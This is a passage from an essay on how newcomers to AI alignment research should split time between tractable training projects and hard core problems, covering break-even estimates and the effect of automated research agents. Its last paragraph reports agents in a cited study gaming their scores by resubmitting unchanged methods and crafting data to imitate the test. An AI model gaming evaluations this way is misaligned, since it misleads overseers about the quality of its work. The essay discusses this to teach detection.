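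If five years are left and every trainee returns to the hard problem, two years of training on a tractable project must raise the yearly chance of success by two-thirds to make up for the lost time. If only half of the trainees return, the training must more than triple that chance. With three years left, it must triple the chance even if everyone returns.

For short projects, the risk that a newcomer never returns to the hard problem matters much more than the time spent. For a newcomer with five years left, a six-month project is worthwhile if it raises their yearly chance of success on the hard problem by just over 11% and they are sure to return. But if half of the people who take such projects never return, it has to more than double that chance.

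Much of the dispute about training is over the ratio b/a, which nobody has measured. Wentworth thinks that people without the right technical background make no progress on the core problem, so a is close to zero and almost any effective training is worthwhile. But he doesn't think easy alignment projects are effective training. Benson-Tilsen worries that researchers absorb the wrong assumptions, which could make b lower than a. Kwa came away from MIRI convinced that experience makes a large difference.

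Nobody has measured r either, and the MIRI group is a poor guide, since its members did things in the other order.

The formula assumes people learn nothing from working on the core. Suppose a newcomer who starts there has a 1% chance of an important result in the first year, and experience adds a quarter of a percentage point each year. Over five years their chances add up to about 7.5%, rather than the 5% they would have without learning. To match that in the remaining three years, someone who spent two years training and was certain to return would need a yearly chance of 2.5%, two and a half times the beginner's.

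It also assumes that somebody pays the beginner for all five years. If funders stop after two, the beginner's overall chance falls to about 2 × a, while a trained researcher with a record might keep their funding for the remaining three years. Training first would then give the better chance even if the researcher learned nothing from it, as long as they were sure to return to the hard problem. If only half of trained researchers returned, training would have to raise the yearly chance by only a third to match the beginner's. This supports Tao's advice to get a secure job first.

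Finally, the formula gives the tractable work itself no value. For example, a researcher with five years left might have a 1% chance per year of succeeding on the core as a beginner and 2% once trained. If training takes two years and leaves an even chance of returning to the core, training first gives a 3% chance of success, against 5% for starting on the core. But a researcher who trains first also spends an average of three and a half years on tractable work. The two plans are equally valuable if each of those years does a little more than half as much good as a beginner's year on the core.

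Tractable work can also do harm. Kwa described to Bird Concept and colleagues a chart with progress in AI capabilities on one axis and progress in alignment on the other. Some kinds of research advance both quickly. If alignment is fairly easy, such research solves it before AI becomes dangerous, but if alignment is very hard, the research mostly makes dangerous AI arrive sooner. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard would have to subtract something for each year of training on such research, and would also have a smaller T.

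### Combining the two

Few people have to do only one kind of work. After his time at MIRI, Gillen planned to divide a couple of months between his practice problems, writing up the parts of his thinking that seemed valuable and safe to share, and exploring two research questions from the month before. The practice problems resembled the ones he cared about, so he didn't have to leave the core problems to practice and then return to them later.

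To practise proving when an optimisation method can be trusted, for instance, a newcomer could write a program that looks for the highest point on a curve by checking evenly spaced positions. If the curve can't rise or fall faster than a known rate, the newcomer can prove that the program gets within a certain distance of the top. Without that assumption, the program could miss a narrow spike between two positions, so the proof fails. The exercise takes a day or two and has a definite answer. It also raises the question of what someone would have to know about a powerful search before trusting its result, which matters for advanced AI.

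A beginner would have difficulty knowing which problems are similar. Gillen had spent months on the core before he wrote his list. Someone who has never worked on the core would probably need a mentor to choose the exercises.

Kwa planned a more gradual approach, starting with clean, tractable problems in computer science and working up to what he called "mildly confused concepts". One of these was mild optimisation, or how an AI could pursue a goal without taking it to extremes. His plan is close to Alon's sequence.

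A researcher can also keep a side project going alongside the core. Nielsen points out in *Principles of Effective Research* that Andrew Wiles kept publishing other work, at a low rate, while trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Nielsen thinks Wiles would otherwise have lost contact with his research community, which would have hurt his work on Fermat too. But Wiles was already an established professor, so he met both of Tao's conditions before he started.

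A beginner could spend four days a week on a tractable project and one on the hardest problems. Over five years, that adds up to a year on the hardest problems, most of it with more skill than the beginner had at the start. The beginner also wouldn't have to give up a successful line of work to return to them. But a tractable project has deadlines and will tend to take over the fifth day. Conceptual work may also suffer if a researcher has to reconstruct a train of thought every week. Setting aside one month in five instead would take the same total time and allow longer concentration.

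Another option is to begin with a short period on the core. Tao says that people are sometimes not ready for a problem, and that it is then often best to set it aside, build skill on related problems and return in a couple of years. A newcomer who has already tried the core will have a better idea of which skills they lack, so they can choose a training project that teaches those skills. They can also set a date to return to the core.

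Alon's lab similarly doesn't let new students and postdocs commit to a problem until they have spent three months reading, discussing and planning. Alon thinks each week spent choosing can save months or years later. A ten-week fellowship would end before those three months were up, but a fellow with a six-month extension could spend the first month as AFFINE's participants did and still have time to finish something.

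Alon also expects projects to change direction. At some point researchers' experiments stop working and their assumptions seem wrong, a stage he calls "the cloud". They may then notice a different problem that is more interesting and more feasible than the original, and he thinks they should feel free to pursue it. A researcher can therefore move from a tractable project to the core, or in the other direction. Mentors can help by not treating either change as a failure.

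The slowest preparation is several years of physics or mathematics. A four-year doctorate with ten years left has the same break-even point as two years of training with five left. With only five years left, the doctorate would have to multiply the yearly chance by five to break even, even if the student were certain to return to alignment. Ngo accepts that the best mentors for research skills are often outside alignment, but he warns that doctorates are long and time may be short. He advises students to make sure their supervisor would be excited about work relevant to alignment. Having such a supervisor also shortens the later move into alignment, and the doctorate remains useful if the student never makes that move.

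### When AI can do the tractable part

A typical tractable project is to take a known fault in AI models, such as a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, and find a training method that reduces it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents this job for ten faults that have public tests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing methods, training a small model for about half an hour at a time, and trying again after seeing the scores.

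For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The agents took a little over six hours on average to get ahead. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150. The comparison favours the agents, since they could revise their methods and the researchers couldn't, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But starting the agents off with a human idea did not improve their results.

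The first author was in Anthropic's fellowship at the time, and the project showed how much of an ordinary fellowship project AI can now do. Having a beginner do such work by hand is therefore less valuable than it was, whatever it teaches them. Chen and colleagues chose faults that a test can score and contrasted them with tasks such as the vault problem, where people can't easily check the answer.

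In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute describe what is likely to remain difficult. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree about whether an answer is good. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgement is also systematically wrong. Their examples include deciding what a test on today's models implies about a more capable one, combining pieces of evidence that may share the same mistake, and choosing which research directions deserve more effort. Training an AI to win human approval on such tasks may only teach it to make errors that people don't notice.

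This gives some support to the AFFINE organisers' claim that finding the right questions will be the scarce skill. But the first two of these tasks involve interpreting results, which people usually learn by producing some. Bowkis and colleagues also expect human researchers to end up much like a funding body evaluating the output of a grant. That is a senior role, and it is unclear how a beginner would qualify for it.

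Employers interviewed by MATS in 2025 predicted that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to carry out technical work, and more people with research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems. Senior engineers were already getting much more out of AI coding tools than junior ones, because they could see when the code was badly designed. Juniors often accepted bad code that somebody then had to rewrite.

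This forecast gives only limited support to starting on the core. When a reader asked how well the predictions in MATS's 2024 report had held up, the interviewer replied that MATS had not formally checked them but that they seemed "directionally correct", and proposed looking again in two years. He added that AI companies now want something like a cross between a Connector and an Iterator, or at least Iterators with extremely good taste. A newcomer who only theorises would fit that description no better than one who only runs experiments.

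The shift also threatens the way people have acquired judgement. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) gives the example of a senior scientist who asks a junior colleague to run a set of simulations and come back with an interpretation. Running them teaches the junior colleague what deserves a second look. If an agent does the work, the senior scientist still gets the results, but nobody learns from producing them. The same essay cites payroll data that show a growing employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them.

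How much a junior researcher loses probably depends on how they use AI. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026), a study of doctoral researchers, distinguishes the task a person delegates from the parts of it they still control. Using AI to suggest alternatives or handle a difficult technical step can let a student attempt work that would otherwise be out of reach, but if the AI also chooses the question and interprets the answer, the student has little left to practise.

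*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) recommends that early-career researchers do the skill-building parts of each phase of research without AI until they can perform and judge them on their own, then hand over more as they improve. Aviation and nuclear control have similar arrangements called "manual gates", points in an automated process where people still do the work by hand to keep the skill. These proposals are sensible, but there is little evidence so far on how well they work in research.

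Fellows will find it hard to follow this advice if their competitors don't. FQxI's *Risky Business* reports a study of 41 million papers in which James Evans and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who didn't and advanced faster in their careers, though more ambitious scientists may simply have been quicker to adopt it. They also found that AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas. If that holds in alignment, AI will make it even easier to build a career on tractable problems, and the resulting papers will reveal less about the person who wrote them.

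AI could also make the training much shorter. Suppose a newcomer with good tools can learn in six months what used to take two years. With five years left, and if the return is certain, the required improvement falls from 67% to 11%. This only holds if the newcomer learns as much as before, rather than just finishing the project sooner. To help with that, a fellow could do one experiment in every batch by hand and look for the mistake in a result that seems too good.

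Mentors could build exercises from the agents' own misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and caught agents cheating in 2.4% of them. Some had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that random variation would raise its score, and others had built training data to imitate the test. A mentor could mix a few of the cheating runs with honest ones and ask a newcomer to pick them out. The newcomer would learn the same afternoon whether they were right, and would be practising a kind of judgement that work on the core also requires.
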